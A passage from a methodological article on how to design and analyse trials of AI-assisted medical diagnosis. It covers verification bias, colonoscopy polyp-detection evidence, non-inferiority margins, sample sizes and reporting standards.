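In the third row, only 2 of the 20 missed cases and 81 of the 810 healthy people whom clinicians cleared get the definitive test, so sensitivity becomes 80 out of 82 and specificity 81 out of 171. In the last row, 12 people with undiscovered disease count as healthy, which makes the clinicians look more accurate than they were.

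If researchers choose the tested tenth at random, they can correct the estimate by counting each of those people ten times, which turns the 2 missed cases back into 20. But the corrected sensitivity depends on two patients. If the sample had contained one missed case, the estimate would have been 89%, and with four it would have been 67%. About one time in eight, the sample would contain none and the estimate would be 100%. The simulation study *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* concerns this situation, in which few people with a negative test have the disease.

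*Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites an older review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

### When the panel sees the AI's answer

If the panel that sets the reference diagnoses knows what the AI suggested, it may lean towards the AI's answers, and the trial then partly measures agreement with the AI. Suppose clinicians working alone and clinicians using the AI diagnose the same 100 yes-or-no cases, and each group gets 80 right, so the true uplift is zero. In 10 of these cases, the AI is wrong and persuades the panel. Clinicians working alone get 8 of those 10 right, while clinicians using the AI get only 3 right because it persuades many of them too. If the panel is right on the other 90 cases, scoring against its diagnoses gives 74 correct for clinicians working alone and 84 for those using the AI, an apparent uplift of 10 percentage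 points.

The panel now marks the AI's wrong answer as correct. Clinicians working alone lose 8 points and gain 2, so their score falls from 80 to 74. Clinicians with the AI lose 3 and gain 7, so their score rises from 80 to 84. The trial reports an uplift of 10 points even though the two arms are equally accurate. To prevent this, the researchers have to hide both the AI's output and the patient's trial arm from the panel.

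### Why a randomised trial cannot observe sensitivity directly

In a screening trial that randomises patients, doctors follow up positive results and send everyone else home. Researchers therefore know how many cases each arm found but not how many it missed. In the invented example, clinicians with AI found 86 cases among their 1,000 patients and clinicians without it found 80.

If *p* is the share of patients with the disease, the detection rate in each arm is *p* × sensitivity. Randomisation makes *p* about the same in both arms, so it cancels in the ratio of the two rates, 86/80 = 1.075. The trial can therefore estimate that sensitivity was 1.075 times as high with the AI, but not whether it rose from 80% to 86% or from 40% to 43%. Similarly, the false alarms, 120 against 90, give an estimate of the ratio of the false-positive rates but not of the rates themselves.

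Follow-up shows how many cases each arm missed and whether the extra cases found with AI mattered. Suppose the AI-assisted arm initially finds 6 more cases than the clinician-only arm, where 20 missed cases are diagnosed later. If only 14 are diagnosed later in the AI-assisted arm, the AI brought forward 6 diagnoses that patients would have received anyway. If 20 are, the 6 extra cases may be overdiagnosis, meaning disease that would never have caused trouble. This is why MASAI, the Swedish breast screening trial by Lång and colleagues, also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds.

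### What each endpoint needs and what it can hide

| Primary endpoint | What it needs | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity with specificity | The reference standard for everyone, or for a random sample of those who tested negative | How serious the missed cases were |
| AUROC | The same, plus graded ratings of suspicion | A change in how readily clinicians suspect disease |
| Detection rate | Confirmation of positive results only | Missed disease and overdiagnosis |
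| Missed disease found later | Large numbers and months or years of follow-up | Missed disease that has not yet surfaced |
| Correct top diagnosis on written cases | An agreed answer and a rule for what matches it | Whether clinicians would have gathered the facts themselves |
| Rubric score | Detailed marking criteria and trained graders | Whether the final diagnosis was right |
| Patient outcomes, such as deaths | The largest trials and the longest follow-up | Which step in a patient's care made the difference |

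In the head-scan study by Novak and colleagues, for example, AUROC hid the readers' greater willingness to call a scan abnormal.

Trials can also judge what clinicians did next, as PROTEUS, a trial of AI for heart ultrasound, did with referrals for angiography.

### Polyp detection in colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel through a flexible tube with a camera and removes small growths called polyps. Detection software analyses the video as the doctor works and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The usual primary endpoint is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous. A pathologist confirms that the growth is an adenoma after its removal.

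Colonoscopy trials verify only the polyps that doctors find, because missed polyps never reach a pathologist. Studies also rarely report sensitivity, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026) from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), because the software is meant to improve on ordinary colonoscopy, which is itself the gold standard.

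*Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, by Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues, pools results from 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients. The adenoma detection rate was 44.7% with the software and 36.7% without it, a ratio of 1.21 (interval 1.15 to 1.28).

Reviews from 2026 estimate the effect of each product separately. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* pools 48 trials with 38,986 patients and reports ratios from 1.15 to 1.26 for the three best-supported products. In the newest review, *Artificial intelligence-based computer-aided detection systems for adenomas during colonoscopy*, published in September, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) included only 21 trials and found significant gains for four of nine products, with ratios from 1.19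 to 1.44.

In *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, ten examiners with more than ten years' experience detected adenomas in 34.5% of patients with the software and 32.9% without it, which is not a significant difference. Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, tested another system at four Taiwanese hospitals whose doctors already found many adenomas. The detection rates were 58.5% with the system and 53.3% without it, and the interval for the difference was −0.1 to 10.5 percentage points. Doctors in such trials know when they have the software, and they may look harder because they are being observed. Hsu and colleagues did blind the pathologists to the trial arm.

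**Missed adenomas.** The detection rate counts a patient once, however many adenomas the doctor finds or misses. Tandem trials address this by giving each patient two colonoscopies in a row, one with the software and one without, in random order. Adenomas found only in the second examination were missed in the first. The miss rate is their share of all the adenomas found across the two examinations.

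Across six tandem trials with 2,018 patients, doctors missed 35% of adenomas without polyp-detection software and 16% with it. Downes, Dadswell and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy*, pooled the tandem trials separately for each product and found miss rates between 0.43 and 0.66 times those of ordinary colonoscopy.

The design somewhat exaggerates how much the software lowers the miss rate. Suppose a doctor finds 70% of adenomas in an ordinary examination and 80% with the software, and the two examinations are independent. Of 100 adenomas, the ordinary examination misses 30, and a second one with the software finds 24 of them. The measured miss rate is therefore 24 of the 94 adenomas found, or 26%. In the opposite order, the software examination misses 20 and the ordinary one finds 14 of them, for a measured rate of 15%.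 The true rates are 30% and 20%, so the ratio should be 0.67, but the measured ratio is 0.58 because the second examination finds a smaller share of the missed adenomas when the software comes first. Doctors may also behave differently the second time, and the design doesn't count adenomas missed in both examinations.

The tandem trials agree well with the trials that used separate groups of patients. In the tandem trials, miss rates of 35% without the software and 16% with it imply that the software raises the number of adenomas found by a factor of 84/65, or 1.29. In the trials with separate groups, the number found per colonoscopy rose from 0.65 to 0.87, a factor of 1.34.

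Most of the extra adenomas found with AI are tiny. *Comparative Efficacy of Different AI Systems for Polyp Detection by Size* (2026) pools 13 trials that counted polyps by size. The gain in detection was 0.21 standard deviations for polyps of 5 mm or less, but only 0.02 for those of 6 to 9 mm and 0.01 for larger ones.

Whether the software finds more advanced lesions depends on how researchers count them. These lesions are larger or more abnormal than others and more likely to become cancer. The share of patients with at least one rose from 11.5% to 12.7% (confidence interval for the ratio 1.02 to 1.32), but the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy was 0.13 with the software and 0.12 without it (confidence interval for the difference −0.01 to 0.02). On a similar measure, ACP's *AI-assisted colonoscopy does not improve detection of advanced neoplasias* (2024) reported no difference.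 Downes and colleagues found that no single product significantly increased the share of patients with advanced adenomas. According to The Hospitalist, a Spanish trial of 3,213 people designed to detect a gain also found no significant increase.

The next table puts the pooled results and the burdens on patients on the same scale. Bretthauer and colleagues also report the simulation behind the last three rows, which covers the ten years after a colonoscopy.

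| Per 10,000 patients | Without software | With software | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one adenoma found | 3,670 | 4,470 | +800 |
| At least one advanced lesion found | 1,150 | 1,270 | +120 |
| At least one harmless polyp found | 2,880 | 3,400 | +520 |
| Need follow-up colonoscopy (simulated) | 2,645 | 3,280 | +635 |
| Bowel cancer (simulated) | 82 | 71 | −11 |
| Death from bowel cancer (simulated) | 15 | 13 | −2 |

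On these figures, about 58 more people need follow-up colonoscopies for each cancer prevented. The benefit is very uncertain because the interval runs from 35 fewer cancers to 17 more. Hsu and colleagues found a milder version of the same trade-off. Harmless polyps were no more common among those removed with the software, but doctors assigned 10.4% of patients to return in three to five years, compared with 7.2% without it. The share due back in three years did not change significantly.

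### Two readings of the colonoscopy trials

Supporters of the software can point out that small adenomas sometimes grow into large ones, and that patients of doctors with high detection rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Hsu and colleagues cite a 3% lower risk for each percentage point increase in the detection rate. If that held for the software, a gain of 8 points would reduce the risk by about 22%.

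Sceptics doubt that the link between higher detection rates and fewer cancers holds for AI. A clinical expert told NICE's committee that less than 0.1% of polyps under 5 mm become cancer. NICE's experts also explained that the link was found before AI was in use and probably reflects better technique, which brings more of the bowel into view. Software can only mark what the camera already shows. This objection also weakens the simulation, which assumes that the link holds and so cannot be evidence for it.

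Expert panels disagreed even when they used the same data. In *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy*, the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against the software, citing very low certainty about its effects on cancer and deaths. The *BMJ* panel, which shared the association's evidence review, published a weak recommendation against routine use in *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (2025). A European panel used the *BMJ* panel's evidence tables and voted 13 to 6 for a weak recommendation in favour of the software. Its two options differed mainly in whether they gave more weight to possibly avoiding cancer or to avoiding extra colonoscopies, anxiety and overdiagnosis. In March 2026 NICE allowed the NHS to use six products for four years while their makers collect more evidence,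 including cancer rates after colonoscopy.

The trials provide strong evidence that the software helps doctors find more small adenomas, but much less evidence about whether patients are better off, largely because of sample size. To have an 80% chance of detecting the differences above, a trial needs about 590 patients per arm if it counts adenomas and 11,600 if it counts patients with advanced lesions. In the simulation, cancers that appear after the colonoscopy would fall from 34 to 23 per 10,000. Detecting that reduction would take about 37,000 patients per arm, followed for ten years.

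### Scoring written cases

Researchers who use written cases have to decide which answers count as correct. Suppose the patient has Legionnaires' disease. A clinician who writes "Legionella pneumonia" has named the same illness, but a computer that compares the text would mark the answer wrong. A clinician who writes only "pneumonia" is partly right, but may choose an antibiotic that does not treat Legionella.

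In the GPT-4 trial, Goh and colleagues gave partial credit, with 2 points for the best final diagnosis and 1 for a plausible or insufficiently specific one. Averaging these points counts two improvements from partly to fully correct the same as one from wrong to fully correct. Because the step from partly to fully correct may not matter to patients, they also analysed the final diagnosis as either wrong or at least partly correct.

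The primary endpoint was a score that rewarded reasoning as well as the correct diagnosis. Physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. The findings were worth up to 12 points and the final diagnosis only 2, so a physician could name the wrong disease and still score well.

Two graders marked each case without knowing which arm the physician was in. If their scores differed by more than 10%, they discussed the case and tried to agree. Blinding matters more here than with a biopsy, because graders may favour the fluent, complete style of an LLM, and that style may also reveal the arm.

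Researchers often report agreement between graders as Cohen's kappa, (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *a* is the observed share of agreement and *c* the share expected by chance. Two graders who each pass half of the answers would agree on 50% by chance, so agreeing on 83% gives a kappa of 0.66. Goh and colleagues also obtained 0.66, using a version that gives credit for near agreement. That level of agreement is respectable, but inconsistent marking adds noise, which makes a real improvement harder to detect.

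It is hard to tell from a rubric gain how many more patients were diagnosed correctly, because the same gain can arise in different ways. Suppose a rubric has 20 points, 2 of them for the final diagnosis, and the average score rises by 1 point. That rise could mean that 50 more patients in every 100 now get the right diagnosis, or that every physician lists one more finding and no diagnosis changes.

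The GPT-4 trial shows how much the choice of measure can matter. The rubric score rose by only 2 percentage points (interval −4 to 8), but the odds ratio for a final diagnosis that was at least partly right was 1.9 (interval 0.9 to 4.0). If 70% of final diagnoses made without GPT-4 had been at least partly right, that odds ratio would mean about 82% with it (interval 68% to 90%). The trial was too small to show whether GPT-4 improved final diagnoses, and the rubric result does not rule out an improvement.

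### Choosing one primary endpoint

A trial should name one primary endpoint before it enrols anyone, because researchers who measure seven can usually find one that improved. These rules help with the choice:

1. Take the endpoint closest to patients' health that the trial can measure in nearly everyone. If it is a substitute, such as the adenoma detection rate, cite the evidence that links it to health and check that the evidence comes from a similar kind of change.
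2. Count the disease that matters. A trial of polyp software that wants to influence purchasing should count advanced lesions, even though it will need about 20 times as many patients.
3. Apply the same reference standard in both arms, and have people who do not know the arm apply it. If only positive results were checked, report detection and not sensitivity.
4. If the endpoint can improve merely because clinicians suspect disease more often, set a limit on the price. A trial might aim for higher sensitivity and require in advance that specificity fall by no more than 3 points.
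5. For written cases, make the correct final diagnosis primary if the claim is about diagnosis, and keep the rubric for explaining how clinicians reached it.
6. Report harms beside the benefit, per the same number of patients and with their own confidence intervals. In screening these include false alarms, harmless findings and extra follow-up. In written cases they include right diagnoses that clinicians abandoned on the AI's advice and dangerous ones that they left off the list.

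## Setting the non-inferiority margin and the sample size

Once planners have chosen a primary endpoint, they have to set its non-inferiority margin, which is a judgement about how much worse AI-assisted diagnosis could perform than clinicians working alone and still be acceptable to patients. The margin is also the main influence on sample size, and one that patients would accept often requires a larger trial than anyone will fund.

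### The hypotheses and the decision rule

Let *C* be the performance of the clinician-only arm, *T* that of the AI-assisted arm and *M* the margin. In the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), the US regulator's guidance for drug trials, the hypotheses take this form:

- Null hypothesis: *C* − *T* ≥ *M*, so the new arm is worse by the margin or more.
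- Alternative hypothesis: *C* − *T* < *M*, so any loss is smaller than the margin.

In a non-inferiority trial, researchers have to produce evidence against the hypothesis that the AI does unacceptable harm, whereas in a superiority trial they test the hypothesis that it brings no gain. They calculate the two-sided 95% confidence interval for the uplift, *T* − *C*, and conclude non-inferiority only if the whole interval lies above −*M*, where *M* is the margin. Only the lower end of the interval matters, so an AI system whose true uplift is exactly −*M* has a 2.5% chance of passing.

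The confidence interval can be drawn as a bar on a horizontal line, with losses to the left of zero, gains to the right and the margin marked at −5 points. The trial's conclusion depends on where the bar lies relative to zero and the margin.

| Interval for the uplift, in points | Verdict with a 5-point margin |
|---|---|
| +1 to +7 | Superior, and therefore also non-inferior |
| −3 to +4 | Non-inferior |
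| −4 to −1 | Non-inferior, although worse than clinicians alone |
| −8 to +3 | Inconclusive |
| −7 to −1 | Worse than clinicians alone, but inconclusive about the margin |
| −12 to −6 | Inferior by more than the margin |

An AI system can meet the criterion for non-inferiority and still be worse than clinicians working alone. If the researchers agreed in advance to accept any loss smaller than 5 points, a confidence interval from −4 to −1 for the difference meets the criterion, even though it rules out equality. Readers therefore need the estimate and its interval as well as the verdict.

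Finding no significant difference is much weaker than showing non-inferiority. Suppose clinicians without AI identify 40 of 50 diseased patients and clinicians with AI identify 35 of 50. Sensitivity is 10 percentage points lower with AI, and the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −27 to +7. The difference is not significant, but the data are compatible with the AI causing clinicians to miss an extra quarter of diseased patients. If the AI really lowered sensitivity by 10 points, a trial of this size would find no significant difference about 79% of the time. Accepting a non-significant result as proof of safety therefore rewards small trials, because they are less likely to detect harm.

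Researchers often make the mistake of claiming non-inferiority when they have tested only for a difference and found no significant one. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* reports this mistake in seven of the 16 articles it reviews. In four articles, the researchers had set no non-inferiority margin.

### The method for drugs

When an effective drug exists for a deadly illness, researchers cannot ethically give some patients a placebo. They compare the new drug with the old one instead, and the comparison must show that the new drug would have beaten a placebo. The FDA recommends doing this with two margins. *M*1 is the whole effect that the old drug can be assumed to have, which researchers usually take from the cautious end of the confidence interval in past placebo trials. *M*2 is the largest loss of that effect that doctors would accept.

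FDA's example is streptokinase, a drug that dissolves clots after a heart attack. In the pooled placebo trials it lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, and the lower end of the confidence interval, 2.1 points, became *M*1. FDA judged that a new clot-dissolving drug had to keep at least half of *M*1, so *M*2 was 1.05 points. A trial of the newer drug reteplase ruled out a death rate 1.05 points higher than streptokinase's, and FDA approved it.

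This reasoning assumes constancy, meaning that the old drug works as well in the new trial as it did in past ones. It also depends on assay sensitivity, a trial's ability to detect a real difference. If streptokinase had done nothing for the patients in the new trial, a useless drug would have looked just as good.

### Why diagnosis rarely has a placebo comparison

The diagnostic equivalent of a placebo trial would randomise patients to have their scans read or left unread. The closest examples are older screening trials that compared mammography with no mammography, but they measured deaths over many years, not sensitivity. Both the images and the treatments have changed since, so the constancy assumption is hard to defend.

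Treating guesswork as the placebo can produce an unacceptably wide non-inferiority margin. Someone who suspected disease in a random 10% of patients would have a specificity of 90% and a sensitivity of 10%. If clinicians had the same specificity and a sensitivity of 80%, their "effect" would be 70 percentage points, and preserving half of it would give a margin of 35 points. The European Medicines Agency's (EMA's) draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), whose consultation closed in May 2026, notes that for drugs too, a large effect over placebo does not make a large loss acceptable.

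Assay sensitivity also matters in diagnostic trials. If the cases are so easy that everyone gets them right, an AI system that misleads clinicians on hard cases will look harmless. Errors in the reference standard can also hide harm. If the expert panel gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question in a random 10% of cases, the observed difference between the arms will be a fifth smaller than the true one, because correct diagnoses in those cases are scored as wrong and wrong ones as correct. A true loss of 6 points would appear as 4.8 and could fall within a 5-point margin.

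Planners can test for this by including a comparison in which they already know there is a difference. In the lung pathology trial by Guo and colleagues, senior pathologists working without the software were about 15 points more accurate than juniors, so the cases could clearly distinguish better readers from worse ones. A trial in which experts and trainees score the same is not good evidence that an AI system is harmless.

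### Three substitutes for a placebo-based margin

A margin *M* on sensitivity is easier to judge when converted to a number of missed cases. The extra misses per 1,000 patients are 1,000 × prevalence × *M*. If 10% of patients have the disease, a 5-point margin allows 5 extra misses per 1,000 patients. If 0.5% have it, as in breast screening, the same margin allows one extra miss per 4,000.

A better way to set the margin is to ask patients and clinicians how many extra misses per 1,000 people tested they would accept in return for a stated benefit, such as same-day results, and divide that by the number of diseased patients per 1,000. At 10% prevalence, two extra misses per 1,000 give a margin of 2 percentage points in sensitivity. The number they accept should depend on the consequences of a miss. A small polyp may still be there at the next colonoscopy, while a missed brain bleed may kill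 the patient that night. EMA recommends consulting experts and patient representatives, especially where clinical evidence is sparse.

Regulators disagree about how far a benefit can justify a wider margin. FDA allows a wider margin when the new drug has another advantage, such as fewer side effects. In its draft, EMA does not accept an advantage that researchers assume at the planning stage, and advises them to test it as a separate endpoint. The European position seems safer for AI-assisted diagnosis. The usual reason to tolerate a small loss of accuracy is that clinicians will save time, and if they do not, patients bear that loss without the expected benefit.

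I would use variation between clinicians to judge whether a non-inferiority margin is absurdly large, but not to set the margin. A 5-point loss in sensitivity may seem ordinary if clinicians typically differ by 9 points, but those differences cancel out in the average, whereas a loss caused by software lowers the average itself. At 10% prevalence, a 5-point loss means 5 more missed cases per 1,000 patients, however much clinicians vary. Basing the margin on this variation would also give the most lenient margins to the services whose clinicians vary most.

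A margin on sensitivity alone ignores false alarms in healthy people. Let *w* be the number of extra false alarms that people would accept to avoid one miss. The net benefit of AI per 1,000 patients, measured in false alarms, is then *w* × (misses avoided) − (false alarms added). In the invented trial from the first section, clinicians with AI avoided 6 misses and raised 30 more false alarms, so AI had a net benefit if *w* was above 5.

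A planner can derive *w* from the risk at which doctors would order the follow-up test. If they would test anyone whose chance of disease is at least 10%, they accept up to nine false alarms for each case found, so *w* = 9. The net change in the invented trial is then 9 × 6 − 30 = +24, with an interval from about −73 to +121. The lower end is equivalent to 8 extra misses per 1,000 patients, so a trial of 1,000 patients per arm would have been inconclusive.

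### Absolute and relative margins

An absolute margin of 5 percentage points in sensitivity allows a larger relative increase in missed disease when clinicians are more accurate. If clinicians identify 80% of disease, the margin allows misses to rise from 20 to 25 in every 100 diseased patients, an increase of a quarter. If they identify 95%, it allows misses to double from 5 to 10. Limiting the increase to a quarter in the second case would require a margin of 1.25 points.

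Relative margins also work better when results in the clinician-only arm differ from what the planners expected. Suppose they expect double reading to find 5 cancers per 1,000 women and allow a loss of 1 per 1,000, or 20%. If double reading finds only 3 per 1,000, the same absolute margin allows a loss of 33%. MASAI, the Swedish breast screening trial, used a relative margin that allowed up to 20% more interval cancers.

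FDA moved from absolute to relative margins for clot-dissolving drugs because deaths after heart attacks were falling, so a fixed number of percentage points would have become too generous. For tenecteplase, one such drug, the limit was 1.14 times the death rate on the established treatment. The upper end of the trial's confidence interval for the ratio of death rates was 1.104, below that limit.

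Some researchers set the margin on the AUROC, which is harder to interpret. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* used a margin of 0.05 in a simulation where AI removed normal-looking mammograms before radiologists read the rest. For a yes-or-no judgement, the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a loss of 0.05 could mean that sensitivity falls by 10 percentage points while specificity stays the same.

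### How successive trials can lower the standard

Successive non-inferiority trials can allow accuracy to decline gradually, which statisticians call biocreep. Suppose clinicians alone detect 80% of cases, and a hospital adopts an AI-assisted procedure that detects 78% after a trial with a 5-point margin. The next product is compared with that procedure, not with clinicians alone, and detects 76%. If this pattern continues, clinicians using the fourth product detect 72% of cases, 8 points fewer than clinicians alone, although no single step exceeded the margin.

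A product that is 2 points worse than its comparator would pass a trial with 1,005 diseased patients per arm about 38% of the time. Because suppliers can keep offering new products and the hospital adopts those that pass, it could eventually adopt a worse one. This risk is especially high for AI systems because suppliers replace them so often.

The FDA guards against this by requiring a comparator whose effect is well defined, ideally by placebo-controlled trials. A hospital can do something similar by comparing every new version with the original performance of clinicians working alone. If the margin is 5 points and the first product was 2 points worse than clinicians alone, the second can be at most 3 points worse than the first. An archive of past cases with reliable reference diagnoses makes this comparison practical, though it cannot show how clinicians will respond to the new version.

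### The number of patients

For two separate arms, the number of diseased patients that each arm needs for a comparison of sensitivity is

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*C*(1 − *C*) + *T*(1 − *T*)] / (*M* − (*C* − *T*))²

where *C* and *T* are now the sensitivities that the planners expect. The value of *z*₁ is 1.96 for a one-sided error of 2.5%. The value of *z*₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance that the trial succeeds if the expectations are right. The first factor is then 7.85.

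If both arms have a sensitivity of 80% and the margin is 5 points, *n* = 7.85 × 0.32 / 0.0025, or about 1,005 diseased patients per arm. At 10% prevalence, that requires enrolling about 10,050 patients per arm. Halving the margin quadruples the sample size, because the formula divides by the square of the margin.

| Margin | True uplift | Diseased patients per arm | All patients per arm at 10% prevalence |
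|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0 | 1,005 | 10,050 |
| 2.5 points | 0 | 4,019 | 40,190 |
| 5 points | −2 points | 2,892 | 28,920 |
| 5 points | +2 points | 493 | 4,930 |

The assumed uplift matters almost as much as the margin, and optimism about the AI reduces the calculated sample size. *A single-center prospective study evaluating the usefulness of artificial intelligence*, on oesophageal cancer, assumed that the AI would be right 83% of the time and endoscopists 78%. With a 10-point margin, 90% power and a one-sided error of 5%, it planned for 238 biopsies. The formula gives the same total, with 119 per group. If the study had assumed that the AI was also right 78% of the time, it would have needed 294 per group, or 361 with the usual one-sided error of 2.5%.

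For rare diseases, an absolute margin on sensitivity soon becomes impractical. ScreenTrustCAD found 4.8 cancers per 1,000 women, and at that rate a trial would have to enrol about 208,000 women per arm to include 1,005 with cancer. A margin on the ratio of detection rates is more practical. If *r* is the lowest acceptable ratio and the true detection rates are equal, the trial needs about 2 × 7.85 / (ln *r*)² detected cancers per arm. Ruling out a 20% loss (*r* = 0.8) takes 316 cancers per arm, or about 63,000 women per arm at 5 cancers per 1,000.

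EMA's draft calls it bad practice to widen the margin just because an affordable trial cannot rule out a loss that matters. It advises researchers to acknowledge that they cannot demonstrate what they wanted to. Researchers can still look for a more efficient design.

**Paired designs.** The uncertainty in a paired design comes only from patients on whom the two assessments disagree, such as the 27 of 269 cancers in ScreenTrustCAD. Let *q* be their share among the diseased. If the two procedures are equally sensitive, the trial needs

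*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × *q* / *M*²

diseased patients in total. With *q* = 10% and a 5-point margin, that is about 314, compared with 2,010 across two separate arms. A value of 10% is realistic, because it matches the share in ScreenTrustCAD. If the two assessments agreed no more often than chance, *q* would be 32% and the trial would need 1,005 diseased patients, which is still half as many as with separate arms.

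The formula treats the readers as fixed, so it does not account for how much results might vary with a different set of readers. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* grouped mammograms by the radiologist who read them when calculating the uncertainty in its results.

A trial may enrol 10,050 patients per arm and find that only 7% have the disease, fewer than planned. FDA suggests monitoring the overall event rate, without looking at the arms separately, and enlarging the trial if the rate is low. In its draft, EMA warns that even blinded changes to the sample size can raise the risk of falsely concluding non-inferiority, and advises against them unless statistical methods control that risk. Where the reference standard gives quick results, planners can avoid this disagreement by fixing the number of diseased patients in advance and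 enrolling until they reach it.

### Allowing for clusters

When a trial randomises clinicians and analyses their patients, the required number of patients increases by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC, called the design effect. *m* is the number of patients per clinician who count towards the endpoint, which for sensitivity includes only diseased patients. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between clinicians.

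Suppose each clinician sees 21 diseased patients, the ICC is 0.05 and average sensitivity is 80%. Sensitivity then varies between clinicians with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The design effect is 1 + 20 × 0.05 = 2, so each arm needs 2,010 diseased patients instead of 1,005, and 96 clinicians.

Running the trial for longer has limited benefit, because a clinician's patients never provide more information than 1/ICC independent patients, which is 20 in this example. A trial with fewer than 51 clinicians per arm therefore cannot reach the equivalent of 1,005 independent patients, however many patients each clinician sees. With 201 diseased patients per clinician, the design effect is 11 and the trial needs 55 clinicians per arm, who see 11,055 diseased patients between them.

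The ICC has to come from earlier data, and small pilot studies estimate it poorly. Planners should calculate the sample size for several plausible values and, if they can, recruit more clinicians instead of more patients per clinician.

### Sensitivity and specificity together

Because clinicians can raise sensitivity by suspecting disease in more people, many trials require non-inferiority on both sensitivity and specificity. *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* compares AI with clinicians on heart tracings and sets the margin at 5 percentage points for each.

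The same margin can have different consequences for sensitivity and specificity. In the hypothetical clinic with 10% prevalence, losing 5 points of sensitivity means 5 extra misses per 1,000 patients, while losing 5 points of specificity means 45 extra false alarms, a 50% increase on the 90 that clinicians raise without AI. Planners should calculate both numbers and may well want a tighter margin for specificity.

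If the trial succeeds only when both tests succeed, each can use the full 2.5% error rate, because passing one by luck is not enough. But requiring both lowers the trial's power, since two independent tests with 80% power each succeed together only 64% of the time. Restoring the joint power to 80% requires about 89% power for each test, which takes 31% more patients.

The loss of joint power depends heavily on the mix of diseased and healthy patients. With 10,050 patients per arm and 10% prevalence, each arm has 9,045 healthy patients, which makes the trial almost certain to rule out a 5-point loss of specificity if specificity is unchanged. Joint power therefore stays at about 80%. It would fall to 64% with a specificity margin of 1.25 points. Reader studies with roughly equal numbers of diseased and healthy cases lose joint power even with ordinary margins.

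In the breast screening study of past mammograms, the researchers also set 5-point margins for both measures, but they used the Holm–Bonferroni correction. With two tests, this correction compares the smaller p-value with half the usual significance level. It is needed if researchers want to claim success on one measure when the other fails.

Some uses of AI can only move sensitivity and specificity in opposite directions. Obuchowski and Bullen describe prescreening, in which an algorithm removes obviously negative images so that clinicians can concentrate on the rest. Unless clinicians read the remaining images differently, removing images can only add misses and prevent false alarms. A sensible trial would then test sensitivity for non-inferiority and workload for superiority.

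### Testing in a fixed order

A trial of AI assistance usually has more than one claim to make, and each extra test is another chance of a false positive. Researchers can avoid splitting the 2.5% error by fixing the order of the tests in advance and stopping at the first failure:

1. Accuracy is non-inferior.
2. Assessment burden is lower.
3. Accuracy is superior.

The total error rate stays at or below 2.5% because the first false claim can occur only at the first untrue hypothesis in the list. Researchers wrongly accept that hypothesis in at most 2.5% of trials, and any later false claims occur only in those same trials.

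The order of the tests should reflect what would make a hospital adopt the system. Reducing burden is of little use if accuracy drops too far, so non-inferiority comes first. Superior accuracy comes last because it is the hardest to show and the case for the system does not depend on it. If the trial does not show a reduction in burden, the researchers cannot formally claim superior accuracy, even if the confidence interval for the difference in accuracy lies entirely above zero. They can still report the interval, but as a finding for another trial to confirm.

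When a trial has a single primary endpoint, FDA allows researchers to test for superiority after showing non-inferiority, without any adjustment. Under EMA's draft, researchers should specify the superiority test in advance as part of a testing procedure that also covers their other claims. Neither regulator accepts the reverse, in which researchers fail to show superiority and then choose a non-inferiority margin that their results satisfy.

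FDA may accept a drug that was supposed to keep 50% of the old drug's effect when the trial shows only that it keeps 48%, because the result still proves that the drug works. Diagnostic trials seldom have a second, looser margin that a result could still meet, so there is less reason to be lenient.

### Why both analyses are expected

Clinicians who ignore the AI make the trial arms look more alike. In a superiority trial this makes a benefit harder to show, so an intention-to-treat analysis is conservative, but in a non-inferiority trial it makes non-inferiority easier to show. The FDA therefore warns that intention-to-treat analysis is not necessarily conservative in non-inferiority trials.

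Suppose the AI lowers its users' accuracy by 6 points, but only half of the clinicians given it use it. The intention-to-treat uplift is −3 points. If its interval runs from −4.8 to −1.2, the trial passes a 5-point margin. Dividing by the share of users, as in the earlier calculation of the complier average effect, gives −6 points for the users, with an interval from −9.6 to −2.4. The system passed largely because half the clinicians did not use it, and a hospital that then made its use compulsory could see accuracy fall by the full 6 points.

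Researchers have traditionally reported a per-protocol analysis as well and looked for non-inferiority in both. This is sensible because the two analyses go wrong for different reasons, but both can still miss a harm. In this example, they would do so if the users were already 3.3 points better than their colleagues, because the per-protocol uplift would then be −2.7 points.

EMA's draft departs from the tradition by recommending that researchers include all randomised patients and generally avoid per-protocol sets in primary and secondary analyses. Researchers should instead define their question in advance, along with how the analysis treats events such as stopping the assigned treatment. Since many reviewers still expect both traditional analyses, it is practical to report them and add an estimate of the effect on users, although these analyses cannot make up for a trial in which few clinicians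 used the AI.

### What trials have to report

The main reporting standard is an extension of CONSORT, the checklist for randomised trials, to non-inferiority and equivalence trials. Piaggio and colleagues published the current version in 2012, according to the EQUATOR Network's *Update to CONSORT checklist for reporting noninferiority and equivalence trials* (2013). It asks researchers to:

- identify the trial as a non-inferiority trial in the title and explain why they chose that design
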